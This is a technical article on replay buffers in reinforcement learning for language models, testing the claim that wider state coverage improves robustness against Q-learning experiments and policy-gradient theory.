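# Replay buffers in reinforcement learning for language models and the argument from state coverage

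## What a replay buffer stores and how a language model can learn from it

A replay buffer stores data from earlier in a training run for use in later training steps. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries something, receives a numerical score called a reward, and adjusts to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Programs that learn to play video games have used replay buffers for over a decade. Large language models have mostly been trained without them, although researchers proposed quite a few in 2025 and 2026. In *Reasoning Cache*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) fill their buffer with short summaries of the model's own earlier reasoning. They defend this choice by arguing that training on a wider range of states makes a model more robust to states it encounters later, a general principle they credit to a 2019 study of an older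 algorithm called Q-learning. Whether this principle holds for language models depends on what counts as a state for such a model and on exactly how training uses the stored text.

### One step of training

Training starts from a problem whose answer a program can check. The model samples a response one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and a complete sampled response is called a rollout. The checking program can be very simple. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes requiring the model to put its final answer to a mathematics problem in a fixed format, such as a box, so that a program can compare it with the known answer. For programming contests, a compiler runs the code against test cases. The model receives the reward for correctness once, at the end, with no indication of which of several thousand tokens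 mattered.

A raw reward is hard to learn from, because a correct answer to an easy problem is unremarkable and a correct answer to a hard one is valuable. What training needs is the advantage: how much better a response scored than the average response from the same starting point. The usual method for language models, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), estimates that average by brute force. It samples a group of $G$ responses to one problem, scores them all, and gives response $i$ the advantage

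$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and std is the standard deviation. Take four responses of which one is correct, with rewards 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the correct response gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Had three of the four been correct, each success would get only 0.58 and the lone failure −1.73. A rare success therefore moves the model more than a common one. Some methods skip the division, in which case the first group's advantages are 0.75 and −0.25.

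The model itself, seen as a rule that gives a probability to each possible next output, is the policy, written $\pi_\theta$, with $\theta$ standing for the model's weights. For a problem $x$ and a response $y$ with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the policy gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[A(x,y)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before $y_t$. The update raises the probability of every token in a response with positive advantage and lowers it for every token in a response with negative advantage, in proportion to the size of the advantage. GRPO also weights each token by an importance ratio, which corrects for changes to the model since it produced the response. The ratio is 1 for a fresh response.

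When all four responses fail, every reward is 0 and equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and so is the whole expression. The same happens when all four succeed. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that if the objective includes a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model, the penalty still produces a gradient, but one unrelated to solving the problem.

This is a common situation on hard problems. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, call a problem "hard" only if the starting model has almost no chance of a single success in 512 attempts. Even on a much easier problem, where the model succeeds once in a thousand tries, a group of 16 responses contains a success only about 1.6% of the time, and the other 98% of groups use computation without teaching the model anything. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University,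 samples extra groups and drops those that are all right or all wrong. When its developers added techniques one at a time, adding this one last raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 42% to 50%. Filtering keeps the batch full of useful groups, but the model still learns nothing from the problems on which it always fails, and those problems are a large part of the reason for wanting to reuse old work.

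### What a state is

The probability in the policy gradient depends on $x$ and $y_{<t}$, the problem and everything written so far. Together these form the state, which is everything the model conditions on when it produces its next output. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set out the correspondence with classical reinforcement learning in their survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. The next token is the action, and the next state is the old state with that token appended. When a language model writes text, the only randomness is in its choice of token, whereas a robot that steps forward may also slip.

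An example from Wu and colleagues shows how much can change while the problem stays the same. Mark writes the squares of several distinct positive integers on a blackboard, and each nonzero digit appears exactly once; the task is to find the smallest possible sum. A model might face this problem in any of these contexts:

- **The problem alone.** The model has to find a way in.
- **The problem and half a solution.** Suppose the half-solution has noticed that no one-digit or two-digit square contains a 7, so that some square on the board has at least three digits, and that the smallest usable ones are 576, 729 and 784. The natural next move is to work through those cases.
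- **The problem and a summary of an earlier attempt.** In the example that Wu and colleagues print, the summary reports that after many trials the only valid combination found was the squares of 1, 3, 5, 6 and 28. Those are 1, 9, 25, 36 and 784, which add up to 855. The model's new reasoning opens by checking that proposal.

These three states have the same correct final answer, but the best next output differs in each. A model can be good at searching from scratch and still be poor at checking someone's claimed result.

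A language model's state is text, so placing the stored text in the model's context restores the state. Returning a robot to the middle of a fall is harder. Agents that write and run code are an intermediate case, because their state also includes files and running programs. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) restores that state by rerunning the stored actions in the environment.

Ordinary training passes through an enormous number of states, one for every token of every rollout, but the current model reaches all of them by itself from a bare problem. However long training runs, it never includes a context holding a summary of three earlier attempts. State coverage means how much of the set of relevant states the training data includes, and how evenly, rather than how many distinct states it contains.

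### Keeping data and throwing it away

Data is on-policy if it was sampled from the current version of the model, and off-policy if it came from an earlier version or another model. On-policy data becomes off-policy when it is kept in a replay buffer, because each update changes the model but not the stored text. The staleness of a piece of text is the number of updates between sampling it and training on it.

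The technique goes back to Lin's *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (1992). Lin thought it wasteful for a learning program to use each experience once and discard it, since some experiences are rare and others are hard to obtain, so Lin's agents stored their experiences and fed them to the learning algorithm again. Replay became famous in 2015, when Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published an agent that played Atari games. It trained on samples from a pool of stored episodes, and Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) report in *From Pixels to Actions* that its performance dropped severely when replay was switched off.

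Lin had already found that replaying actions the current policy would no longer take can mislead the learner, so Lin's agents skipped any stored action whose current probability was below a threshold. The agent with a separate policy network was quite sensitive to the threshold, and the Q-learning agent was much less so. This matters for language models because GRPO, like the more sensitive agent, adjusts a policy directly, using scores meant to describe how that policy behaves now.

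Most language-model training avoids the difficulty by not replaying. Yang and colleagues describe current practice as overwhelmingly on-policy, meaning that training samples fresh rollouts, takes a few gradient steps on them, and discards them. In *DeepSeek-R1*, a typical example, each round of sampling produces 8,192 responses, which the training code splits into 16 batches and uses once. The model has been updated 15 times by the time it trains on the last batch, so strictly speaking, those responses are slightly off-policy, but researchers conventionally call this on-policy training. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (November 2026) still describes discarding rollouts after each update as typical.

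Training software often has a "rollout buffer", which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes from a replay buffer. The software fills the rollout buffer with fresh responses, trains the model on them, and then empties it. Generating responses takes 60–70% of the running time of such training, according to the guide, which explains the appeal of using a response more than once.

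### One stored response, two uses

Suppose the model produced a correct 1,000-token response to the blackboard problem 50 updates ago, and the buffer still holds it. We can use the response in two quite different ways.

The first is to use it as a target. The training code feeds the problem and the stored response through the current model, reads off the probability that the model now gives to each of the 1,000 stored tokens, and pushes those probabilities up or down. The current model writes nothing. With $y$ for the stored response, the gradient is

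$$A(y)\sum_{t=1}^{1000}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

before any correction for staleness. All 1,000 tokens receive gradient. The advantage may be stale too. If the response was the only success among four when the model wrote it, its recorded advantage is 1.73; if the current model solves the problem three times in four, a success now deserves 0.58. Supervised fine-tuning on stored correct answers is also a use as a target, with the advantage replaced by a constant.

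The second is to use it as a condition, meaning text that sits in the context and that the update does not train the model to produce. The training code might keep the first 400 tokens as a prefix, place them after the problem, and let the current model write, say, four new continuations. The checker scores each one and GRPO compares the four with each other. For a continuation $z$ the gradient is

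$$A(z)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z_t\mid x,y_{1:400},z_{<t})$$

and it contains no term for the 400 stored tokens. They influence the update only by determining the state from which the model wrote $z$. A summary works the same way: a short text replaces the 1,000 tokens, and the model reasons afresh with the summary in view.

| Use of the stored response | Context before the trained tokens | Source of the trained tokens | Tokens that receive gradient |
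|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Problem | Earlier version of the model | All 1,000 stored tokens |
| Condition, as a prefix | Problem and first 400 stored tokens | Current model | The new continuation only |
| Condition, as a summary | Problem and summary | Current model | The new reasoning only |

Stored tokens contribute to the gradient unless the programmer deliberately excludes them, which is called masking. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* explains that without masking, the stored prefix would be assigned the advantage of whatever the current model wrote next, so a bad continuation would lower the probability of a good prefix that the current model did not write.

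Using buffer text as a training target carries different risks from using it as a condition. Setlur and colleagues object to targets because the current policy gives very low probability to the old correct responses they want to reuse on hard problems, and training directly on such text tends to be unstable. When the text is a condition, the current model generates all the tokens it is trained on, even if the text before them is old or came from another source. Wu and colleagues rely on this when they describe their summaries as "conditioning inputs rather than optimization targets". But the starting states now come from the buffer, and training on a different mix of starting states can in general pull the model away from the original goal of solving the problem given nothing else. Setlur and colleagues raise this concern and prove that it does not arise under certain assumptions about the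 prefixes.

### The argument from state coverage

Wu and colleagues give two reasons for storing summaries. One is practical: the model can train on late rounds of reasoning without first generating all the earlier rounds. The other is the argument from coverage, which they put in a single sentence and which comes apart into three steps:

1. Drawing on the buffer widens the set of states in which the model trains.
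2. The model therefore learns to act well in more states.
3. Its performance therefore suffers less when the states at test time differ from those in training.

Each step is an empirical claim that could be false even if the others are true. A buffer of a thousand near-identical summaries is large but adds almost no coverage, so the first step depends on what the buffer contains and how training samples from it.

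The second step does not always hold under GRPO. All the responses in a group may succeed if the summary reveals the right answer, or fail if it is badly misleading. In either case the advantages are zero, so the model learns nothing from visiting that state. Spreading a fixed number of updates over more states also leaves fewer for each.

The third step is the hardest to check. Test states can differ from training states in ways that the buffer never sampled, for instance when a different model writes the summaries. A higher test score after training with a buffer does not by itself show robustness, because the buffer may have supplied more groups with mixed results, and so more gradient. An experiment could separate the two explanations by changing the states at test time and comparing how far performance falls for models trained with and without the buffer.

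## Tests in small environments: why replay helped Q-learning

Wu and colleagues cite *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* (Fu, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) for the value of state coverage, but that study had a different purpose from theirs. It investigated which of several suspected problems, including small networks, too few samples, and changing training data, most harms Q-learning with neural networks. Fu, Kumar and colleagues used coverage to explain why replay buffers helped, so the evidence for it depends on how Q-learning works.

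### Q-learning and the Bellman error

GRPO adjusts a policy directly, whereas Q-learning estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each state $s$. The policy then takes the action with the highest estimate. The value is the total reward the agent will collect if it takes that action and acts as well as possible afterward. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

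To improve its estimates, the algorithm repeatedly applies the Bellman backup:

$$(\mathcal{T}Q)(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the immediate reward and $s'$ is the next state. The new estimate for one state uses the current estimate for the next one, which may be wrong. Updating one estimate from another is called bootstrapping. Suppose an agent in a corridor earns a reward of 1 for stepping through the last door, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The first backup gives the last step a value of 1, the second gives the step before it 0.9, and the third gives the one before that 0.81.

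Replay suits Q-learning because a stored step, made up of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, remains a true record of the environment however much the policy has changed since. The advantages stored when training a language model can become outdated as the policy changes.

If the agent keeps a separate table entry for every state and action, repeated backups converge on the correct values. A neural network has no separate entries, so changing one estimate moves others. Fitted Q-iteration (FQI) is the version of the algorithm for this case. In each round it computes targets from the current estimates and then trains the network to match them:

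$$Q^{t+1} = \arg\min_{Q'}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mu}\Big[\big(Q'(s,a) - (\mathcal{T}Q^t)(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

The quantity in the outer brackets is the squared Bellman error. Coverage affects the loss through the distribution $\mu$, which sets how much each state-action pair counts. A network that cannot match every target will match the heavily weighted ones and fit the others less well.

Leaving a state out of $\mu$ can make the value estimates diverge, as a two-state example in the appendix of Fu and colleagues' paper shows. All rewards are zero, so the correct value of both states is zero. The approximator has a single adjustable number $w$ and estimates the value of state 1 as $w$ and state 2 as $2w$. The only action in state 1 leads to state 2. If the data contains only that step, each round sets $w$ to $\gamma \times 2w$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $w$ goes from 1 to 1.8 to 3.24 and grows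 without limit, because the target depends on the estimate for state 2, which no data corrects. If a step from state 2 back to state 1 is added and given half the weight, the best fit multiplies $w$ by 0.72 each round, and the estimates shrink to zero.

### Replacing parts of the algorithm with exact calculations

In an ordinary training run the network's limitations, the shortage of samples and the changing data all act at once. Fu and colleagues separated them by working in environments so small that a computer can list every state and calculate the correct values. They could then replace any part of the algorithm with an exact calculation, which they call an oracle, and see what difference it made. They compared three versions:

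| Version | Training data in each round | Targets | Sources of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-FQI | Every state and action, weighted by a chosen $\mu$ | Exact | The network, and changes in $\mu$ and the targets |
| Sampled-FQI | Samples from $\mu$ | Estimated from one sampled next state | All of the above, plus sampling error |
| Replay-FQI | Samples from a buffer of past steps | Estimated from one sampled next state | The same, with older data |

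Replay-FQI closely resembles the deep Q-network (DQN), the Atari agent that made replay famous.

Four of the eight environments were grid mazes, with 16 × 16 or 64 × 64 positions and different ways of encoding the agent's position. In some mazes the network received a random vector for each position, which made positions easy to confuse. The other four environments were a chain of states with a reward only at the end, a pendulum to swing upright, a car that must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and a random graph of 256 states. Scores are fractions of what the optimal policy earns. The networks had two hidden layers with 4 to 256 units in each.

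Fu and colleagues tried setting $\mu$ to uniform weights over all states and actions, or to the visits of the current policy, the optimal policy, or a random policy. They also tried prioritized weights, proportional to the size of the Bellman error. To imitate an unlimited replay buffer, they averaged the visits of either every policy so far or the last ten.

### What replay fixed

Runaway estimates like those in the two-state example were rare. Fu and colleagues counted a run as divergent if its largest Q-value exceeded ten times the correct one, and 0.9% of their runs with function approximation diverged. Small networks, however, converged to worse solutions than they were capable of representing.

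Overfitting was more serious. To measure it, Fu and colleagues recorded the sequence of Q-functions from one training run. They then repeated each round's fit with different amounts of on-policy data, or with data from a replay buffer, and calculated the exact Bellman error over the states and actions that the current policy visits. More on-policy samples lowered the error. The buffer gave the lowest error, although its data came from older policies and so did not match the distribution used for scoring. Fu and colleagues attribute this to reduced overfitting and good coverage. The comparison does not separate the two, since a buffer can supply both more distinct samples and more varied ones.

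Fu and colleagues found that returns had very little correlation with how much the training distribution shifted between successive steps. This counts against the usual explanation for replay, which had been that it steadies training because a large buffer changes slowly, whereas on-policy data changes with the policy. They measured the shift by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Replay greatly reduced the shift, which was largest with prioritized weighting and second largest with on-policy weighting. Prioritized weighting still performed well.

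Moving targets did little harm either. When Fu and colleagues made the targets change more slowly, learning usually took longer and ended no better. The exceptions were their smallest networks, with 4 and 16 units per layer, which did slightly better with slower targets.

### Why breadth might matter

With steadiness apparently ruled out, Fu and colleagues looked at how evenly each $\mu$ spreads its weight, using Exact-FQI to avoid sampling error. Uniform, replay and prioritized weights gave the highest returns across all network sizes. Returns generally rose with entropy, a measure of evenness.

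A buffer that mixes data from different policies can have higher state entropy than the data from any one of them. For example, in an environment with four states, A, B, C and D, an early policy might split its time equally between A and B, and the current policy between C and D. Each policy's state distribution has an entropy of 1 bit. A buffer with equal amounts of data from both has a quarter of its weight on each state and an entropy of 2 bits, the maximum for four states. If both policies had split their time equally between A and B, the buffer would be just as large, but its entropy would still be 1 bit.

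The buffer also makes the training data change less in this example. On-policy data shifts from {A, B} to {C, D}, a total variation distance of 1, while the buffer's data shifts from {A, B} to all four states, a distance of 0.5. Replay's benefit could therefore come from broader state coverage or from steadier data, and we can't tell which from replay alone. The good results of prioritized weighting favor coverage, because prioritized weighting doesn't keep the data steady.

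Weights can matter even when no state is missing from the data, as a four-state example from *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (2021) shows. The first action is correct in one state, A, and the second action is correct in another, B. The approximator uses a single number for the value of the first action in both states, multiplied by 1.25 in B. Fitting that number to one state generally worsens the fit in the other, so the proportions of the data help determine in which states the agent acts correctly.

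The entropy result is only a trend across a handful of weightings, and nobody varied the entropy alone. Prioritized weights differ from on-policy weights in breadth, but they also direct training to where the estimates are worst.

### Prioritized replay and adversarial feature matching

The idea of favoring large errors came from Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*. To motivate it, they described a chain of $n$ states in which one action advances and the other ends the episode. An agent choosing at random reaches the reward with probability $2^{-n}$, so its buffer fills with nearly identical failures and the rare success hardly ever comes up for replay. Their method gives stored step $i$ the probability

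$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^\alpha}{\sum_k p_k^\alpha}, \qquad p_i = |\delta_i| + \epsilon$$

where $\delta_i$ is the Bellman error on that one step and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps every probability above zero. With $\alpha = 0$, all steps are equally likely. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the setting they chose for this formula, two steps with errors of 0.9 and 0.1 have probabilities of about 79% and 21%.

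Replaying some steps more often than they occurred biases the estimates. To compensate, Schaul and colleagues multiply each update by $(1/(N P(i)))^\beta$, where $N$ is the number of stored steps and $P(i)$ is the probability of drawing step $i$. They gradually raise $\beta$ to 1, where the correction is complete. Adding one version of this scheme to DQN raised its median score on 49 Atari games from 48% of human performance to 106% and improved its score on 41 of them. They also warned that always replaying the steps with the largest errors confines training to a small part of the buffer and encourages overfitting, so they draw steps at random.

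Fu and colleagues designed a method of their own, adversarial feature matching (AFM), that seeks out large errors while keeping the weights broad. It sets two networks against each other. One chooses weights $p_\phi$ to make the Bellman error as large as possible, and the Q-network adjusts itself to make that error small:

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi\ \mathbb{E}_{p_\phi}\big[(Q_\theta(s,a) - y(s,a))^2\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Big\|\mathbb{E}_{p_\phi}[\Phi(s)] - \tfrac{1}{N}\sum_i \Phi(s_i)\Big\| \le \varepsilon$$

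Here $y$ is the target value and $\Phi(s)$ is the output of the Q-network's last hidden layer, which represents the state. Without the constraint, the first network could put all its weight on the single largest error. The constraint keeps the weighted average of $\Phi(s)$ close to its average in the buffer. Suppose $\Phi(s)$ is one number, equal to 0 for half the stored states and 1 for the rest. Each half must then keep about half the total weight, but within each half the weight can concentrate on the states with the largest errors. This pushes the Q-network to distinguish states that it had represented alike.

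In Exact-FQI, AFM matched uniform weighting and beat prioritized weighting, and its advantage was clearest in very small networks. Fu and colleagues also tested AFM on simulated robots from a standard benchmark, using two algorithms that pair a Q-network with a policy network. It improved results substantially with TD3 and slightly with soft actor-critic (SAC). These gains are weak evidence for coverage in particular, because AFM also targets large errors and pushes the network toward better descriptions of states.

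### When samples are limited

Exact-FQI trains on every state in every round, which no practical agent can do. Fu and colleagues also compared the weightings in the small environments with a replay buffer and a limited number of samples. The scores below are averages over five random seeds, as fractions of the optimal policy's return:

| Weighting or sampling rule | 16 units per layer | 64 units per layer |
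|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Uniform over states and actions | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Current policy's visits | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Optimal policy's visits | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Prioritized weights | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Prioritized replay (Schaul and colleagues) | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| AFM, reweighting samples | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| AFM, choosing samples | 0.43 | 0.51 |

Uniform weighting has the highest possible entropy, and it was among the best choices in Exact-FQI. Here it scores 0.19 and 0.25, while on-policy weighting, one of the narrower choices, scores 0.45 and 0.39. Fu and colleagues give no error bars, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little, but on-policy weighting more than doubles the uniform score in the smaller network. The results in this table therefore contradict the general rule that wider weighting is better.

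A likely reason, which Fu and colleagues do not test, is that uniform weighting wastes a limited supply of samples. In a large maze with 4,096 positions, a uniform batch of 128 samples, the size they used for AFM, covers at most about 3% of the positions, and many of the samples will be from places the agent never goes. Exact-FQI avoids this problem because it always includes every position.

Weighting states by how often the optimal policy visits them does not work well either. It scores below weighting by the current policy's visits in both networks, and in the larger one it has the lowest score in the table. An agent that still makes mistakes needs accurate values in the states its mistakes lead to, and an optimal policy rarely visits those states. With 64 units, the most successful rules are prioritized replay and AFM, which start from the states the agent's own policies have visited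 and then favor those with large errors. These results suggest that Q-learning benefits from broad coverage of the states the learner is likely to reach.

The statement most favorable to the coverage argument appears only in the preprint, which Wu and colleagues cite. In it, Fu and colleagues describe AFM's results as consistent with the hypothesis that coverage "is the most important property in a sampling distribution". They left that sentence out of the version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They also changed the introduction to say that broader distributions "often perform better", where they had reported a clear pattern in the preprint. They moved the robot results to an appendix and removed a remark from the main text that prioritized replay had worked poorly on the robots. The scores in the table stayed the same, and they still describe high-entropy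 distributions as highly effective in the published conclusion.

### Old data, fresh data and another agent's data

A real buffer covers more states by keeping data from old policies, so broader coverage usually means older data. In *Off-Policy Policy Gradient Algorithms by Constraining the State Distribution Shift*, Islam, Teru and colleagues (2019) varied the age of the replayed data directly, using TD3, SAC and the related algorithm DDPG on simulated robots. In one experiment, the agent could replay only steps that were at least a certain number of episodes old. The agent performed worse as this minimum age increased, and sampling from the whole buffer always worked best.

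In another experiment, Islam and colleagues let the agent replay only the most recent episodes, and their conclusions are in tension. Discussing the DDPG curves, they write that the most recent samples are often the most useful. In their summary, they write that an agent needs a wide range of samples to cover the state space, and that the full buffer offers no particular advantage once a shorter window covers enough. They report in the appendix that restricting TD3 and SAC to recent data made them worse, especially on two walking and hopping robots whose buffers were shorter to begin with. The delay and window results are compatible if an agent needs some data from its current part of the state space and also benefits from more varied data.

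Islam and colleagues then penalized the difference between the states in the buffer and the states that the current policy visits. This improved DDPG and TD3 in every environment they show, and SAC in two out of three. Fu and colleagues had found that shift hardly matters, but they measured a different shift, the change in the training data from one round to the next. Both findings can hold because a huge buffer of old data changes little from round to round but can still be far from what the agent now does.

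Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay*, separated the number of stored steps from their age. They trained Rainbow, an improved relative of DQN, on 14 Atari games. By changing how many steps the agent took between updates, they could make a buffer larger without making its contents older. The table gives the median change in score relative to the standard setting for some of the combinations they tried:

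| Age of the oldest policy, in updates | 100,000 steps stored | 1 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million | −74.9% | −77.4% | −54.6% |
| 2.5 million | −78.1% | −56.8% | +28.7% |
| 250,000 | −70.0% | 0 (standard) | +18.3% |
| 25,000 | −31.9% | +16.9% | not run |

Agents generally did better with a larger buffer at a given data age, and with fresher data at a given buffer size. All the agents received the same number of updates, but they played different amounts. The agent whose buffer held 10 million steps, none older than 250,000 updates, played ten times as much as the standard agent, so part of its advantage may come from the extra experience. The three agents on the diagonal from −31.9% through 0 to +28.7% give a cleaner comparison because they played equally often per update. Among these, agents with larger buffers did better even though their data was older.

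Older data helped in two games with very rare rewards, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. Agents that replayed only recent data seemed unable to find the reward, and those two games account for the drop from +28.7% to +18.3% in the last column. Problems that a language model almost never solves also give sparse rewards.

The benefit of a larger buffer also depended on the learning rule. Enlarging the buffer from 1 million to 10 million steps improved Rainbow's performance by 28.7% and the original DQN's by only 0.1%, so coverage that helps one algorithm can evidently be useless to a closely related one. Fedus and colleagues added Rainbow's components to DQN one at a time, then removed them from Rainbow one at a time, and traced the difference to $n$-step returns. This rule adds up the rewards received over several steps, three in their standard setting, before using an estimate of later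 rewards, rather than after a single step. Its targets vary more from sample to sample. A larger buffer may even out that variation, but their tests supported this only as a partial explanation.

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) tested whether an agent can learn well from good data that another agent collected. They trained two DQN-style agents side by side on the same batches in the same order. The active agent chose the actions in the game, while the passive agent only learned from the resulting data. Across 57 Atari games, the passive agent generally failed to learn adequately from data that was sufficient for the active agent. After long training, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average.

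In a harsher version, both agents began as exact copies of one trained agent. The active copy stopped learning but kept playing, and the passive copy trained on the resulting data. The passive copy's performance collapsed in all but the easiest games. The data covered the states on the agent's usual path very well, but not all the actions available in those states, because it contained few examples of actions the agent did not favor. The network's estimates for those actions drifted, and eventually one of them exceeded its estimate for the right action.

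The passive agent did better relative to the active agent when the active agent behaved more randomly, which supports the case for coverage. A larger buffer helped somewhat, but mostly delayed the decline. Giving the passive agent some of its own experience helped most. The gap narrowed substantially when 10–20% of its data came from steps it had taken itself, and closed when half did. A language model that conditions on stored text still writes every continuation itself, so it has some of this protection, but a model that uses stored responses as targets has it only for the fresh responses in the batch.

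### From value functions to language models

Fu and colleagues scored every agent in the environment where it had trained. Their results show how well an agent learns a task when $\mu$ changes, but not how far its performance falls when the states at test time are unfamiliar. Schaul and colleagues came a little closer to testing this, because they started their Atari tests from positions that human players had reached, so an agent could not simply repeat one memorized game. But they compared two ways of sampling from a buffer, and did not measure how much the change of starting position reduced either agent's performance.

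The larger obstacle is bootstrapping. In Q-learning, a badly estimated state damages the targets for every state that leads to it, so covering that state protects the others. This is why the missing state made learning fail in the two-state example, and why error bounds favor a more uniform $\mu$. Most reinforcement learning for language models has no such chain of estimates, because it scores complete responses. If the buffer that Wu and colleagues use lacks some kind of summary, the model gets no practice with that kind, but no false value spreads to the rest of training.

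Ostrovski and colleagues found that coverage can matter without bootstrapping. Giving the passive agent the same targets as its active twin closed only a small part of the gap, and the collapse persisted even when they trained the network on complete observed returns. They concluded that the network fails because it extrapolates wrongly where it has too little data, and that bootstrapping amplifies the problem. Any neural network, including a language model, can extrapolate wrongly. But the Q-learning agent always takes the action with the highest estimate, so one inflated estimate for an action it has hardly tried can change what it does. GRPO on fresh responses, by contrast, raises a token's probability only after a response containing it has scored above its group's average.

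## Theory: how the choice of starting states affects learning

One version of the coverage argument does not depend on bootstrapping and is older than deep Q-learning. In *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade and Langford (2002) studied policy gradient methods that rarely visit the states most important for learning. They proved that starting episodes from different states can fix this problem.

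### Why a policy gradient neglects rare states

Written as a sum over states and actions, the policy gradient is

$$\nabla \eta_D(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} d_{\pi,D}(s)\,\nabla\pi(a\mid s)\,Q_\pi(s,a)$$

Here $D$ is the distribution of real starting states, and $\eta_D(\pi)$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ from those starts. $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy. $d_{\pi,D}(s)$ is the share of time the policy spends in state $s$, with later steps counting for less. A state that takes up a millionth of the policy's time gets a millionth of the weight, however much the policy could gain by acting differently there.

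Kakade and Langford illustrate this with a chain of states that has a goal at one end. Two of the three actions lead away from the goal. An agent that chooses actions at random needs $3(2^n-n-1)$ steps on average to reach it, which is about $10^{15}$ for $n=50$. Until then, every gradient estimate is zero. This is fairly accurate as an estimate of the gradient's size, but it doesn't show which way to change the policy. Using data from another policy that does reach the goal doesn't help either, because the importance ratios needed to correct for the difference between the policies would be exponentially large.

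Learning can also make a state rare. In a second example with two states, the agent at first spends 80% of its time in one and 20% in the other. As it improves its behavior in the first state, it stays there more, and its time in the second falls as low as one part in ten million. The agent must act well in the second state to earn more reward, so its reward stays flat for a very long time.

### The mismatch ratio

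The remedy is a restart distribution $\mu$, which lets the agent begin episodes in states it would seldom reach by itself. Kakade and Langford's algorithm, conservative policy iteration, improves the policy in small steps under $\mu$. It stops when no change of actions would bring an average advantage of more than about $\varepsilon$ over the states the policy visits. The final policy $\pi$ then satisfies

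$$\eta_D(\pi^*)-\eta_D(\pi)\ \le\ \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\left\|\frac{d_{\pi^*,D}}{d_{\pi,\mu}}\right\|_\infty\ \le\ \frac{\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left\|\frac{d_{\pi^*,D}}{\mu}\right\|_\infty$$

where $\pi^*$ is an optimal policy and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The double bars mean the largest value over all states. The ratio therefore compares how often the optimal policy visits a state with how often training does, and takes the worst case. Suppose the optimal policy spends 10% of its time in some state and training spends 0.01% there. The ratio is at least 1,000, and an average advantage of 0.001 over the training states could conceal an advantage of up to 10 in that one.

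*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) calls this quantity the distribution mismatch coefficient. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) explains that it is finite only if the training distribution gives nonzero probability to every state the optimal policy visits. Under a uniform training distribution, it never exceeds the number of states.

Kakade and Langford prove the same inequality with any other starting distribution in place of $D$. This is the closest theoretical result to the third step of Wu and colleagues' argument, that broad training protects a policy when test states differ from training states. But the inequality gives only an upper limit, so a policy may perform poorly when the ratio is large but need not, and when the ratio is infinite there is no limit at all.

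A policy that is optimal from every state does best under both $\mu$ and $D$. But a real model can represent only a restricted class of policies, and the best policy in that class under $\mu$ may do badly under $D$. Kakade and Langford suggest mixing some real starts into the restart distribution, and choosing $\mu$ using prior knowledge of where an optimal policy goes. A stored correct response provides this kind of knowledge.

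### Munos's bounds for value-based methods

Methods that learn values need wider coverage than this. Under the traditional guarantee for approximate value iteration, the final policy falls short of the optimum by at most $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the largest error in any state. With $\gamma=0.9$, the multiplier is 180. Munos (2007) objected in *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration* that the usual fitting methods minimize an average error, which can be small even when the error in a few states is large. In *Finite Time Bounds for Sampling Based Fitted Value Iteration*, Szepesvari and Munos call it "both unrealistic and unnecessary" to demand a good fit everywhere.

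Their alternative uses the average error and pays for it with a coverage term. As *On Effective Scheduling of Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) restates the result, with high probability and after enough rounds and samples,

$$L_K\ \le\ \epsilon+\frac{2\gamma\,e_\mu}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\sqrt[p]{C_{\rho,\mu}}$$

The left side, $L_K$, is the policy's shortfall after $K$ rounds, averaged over the test distribution $\rho$, with $p$ controlling how heavily large shortfalls count. On the right, $e_\mu$ is the average error over the training distribution $\mu$ when the best available function approximates a Bellman backup. The sampling error $\epsilon$ shrinks with more data. The concentrability coefficient $C_{\rho,\mu}$ measures how much more often a policy starting from $\rho$ could visit a state than the state appears under $\mu$, allowing the policy to change its behavior at every step.

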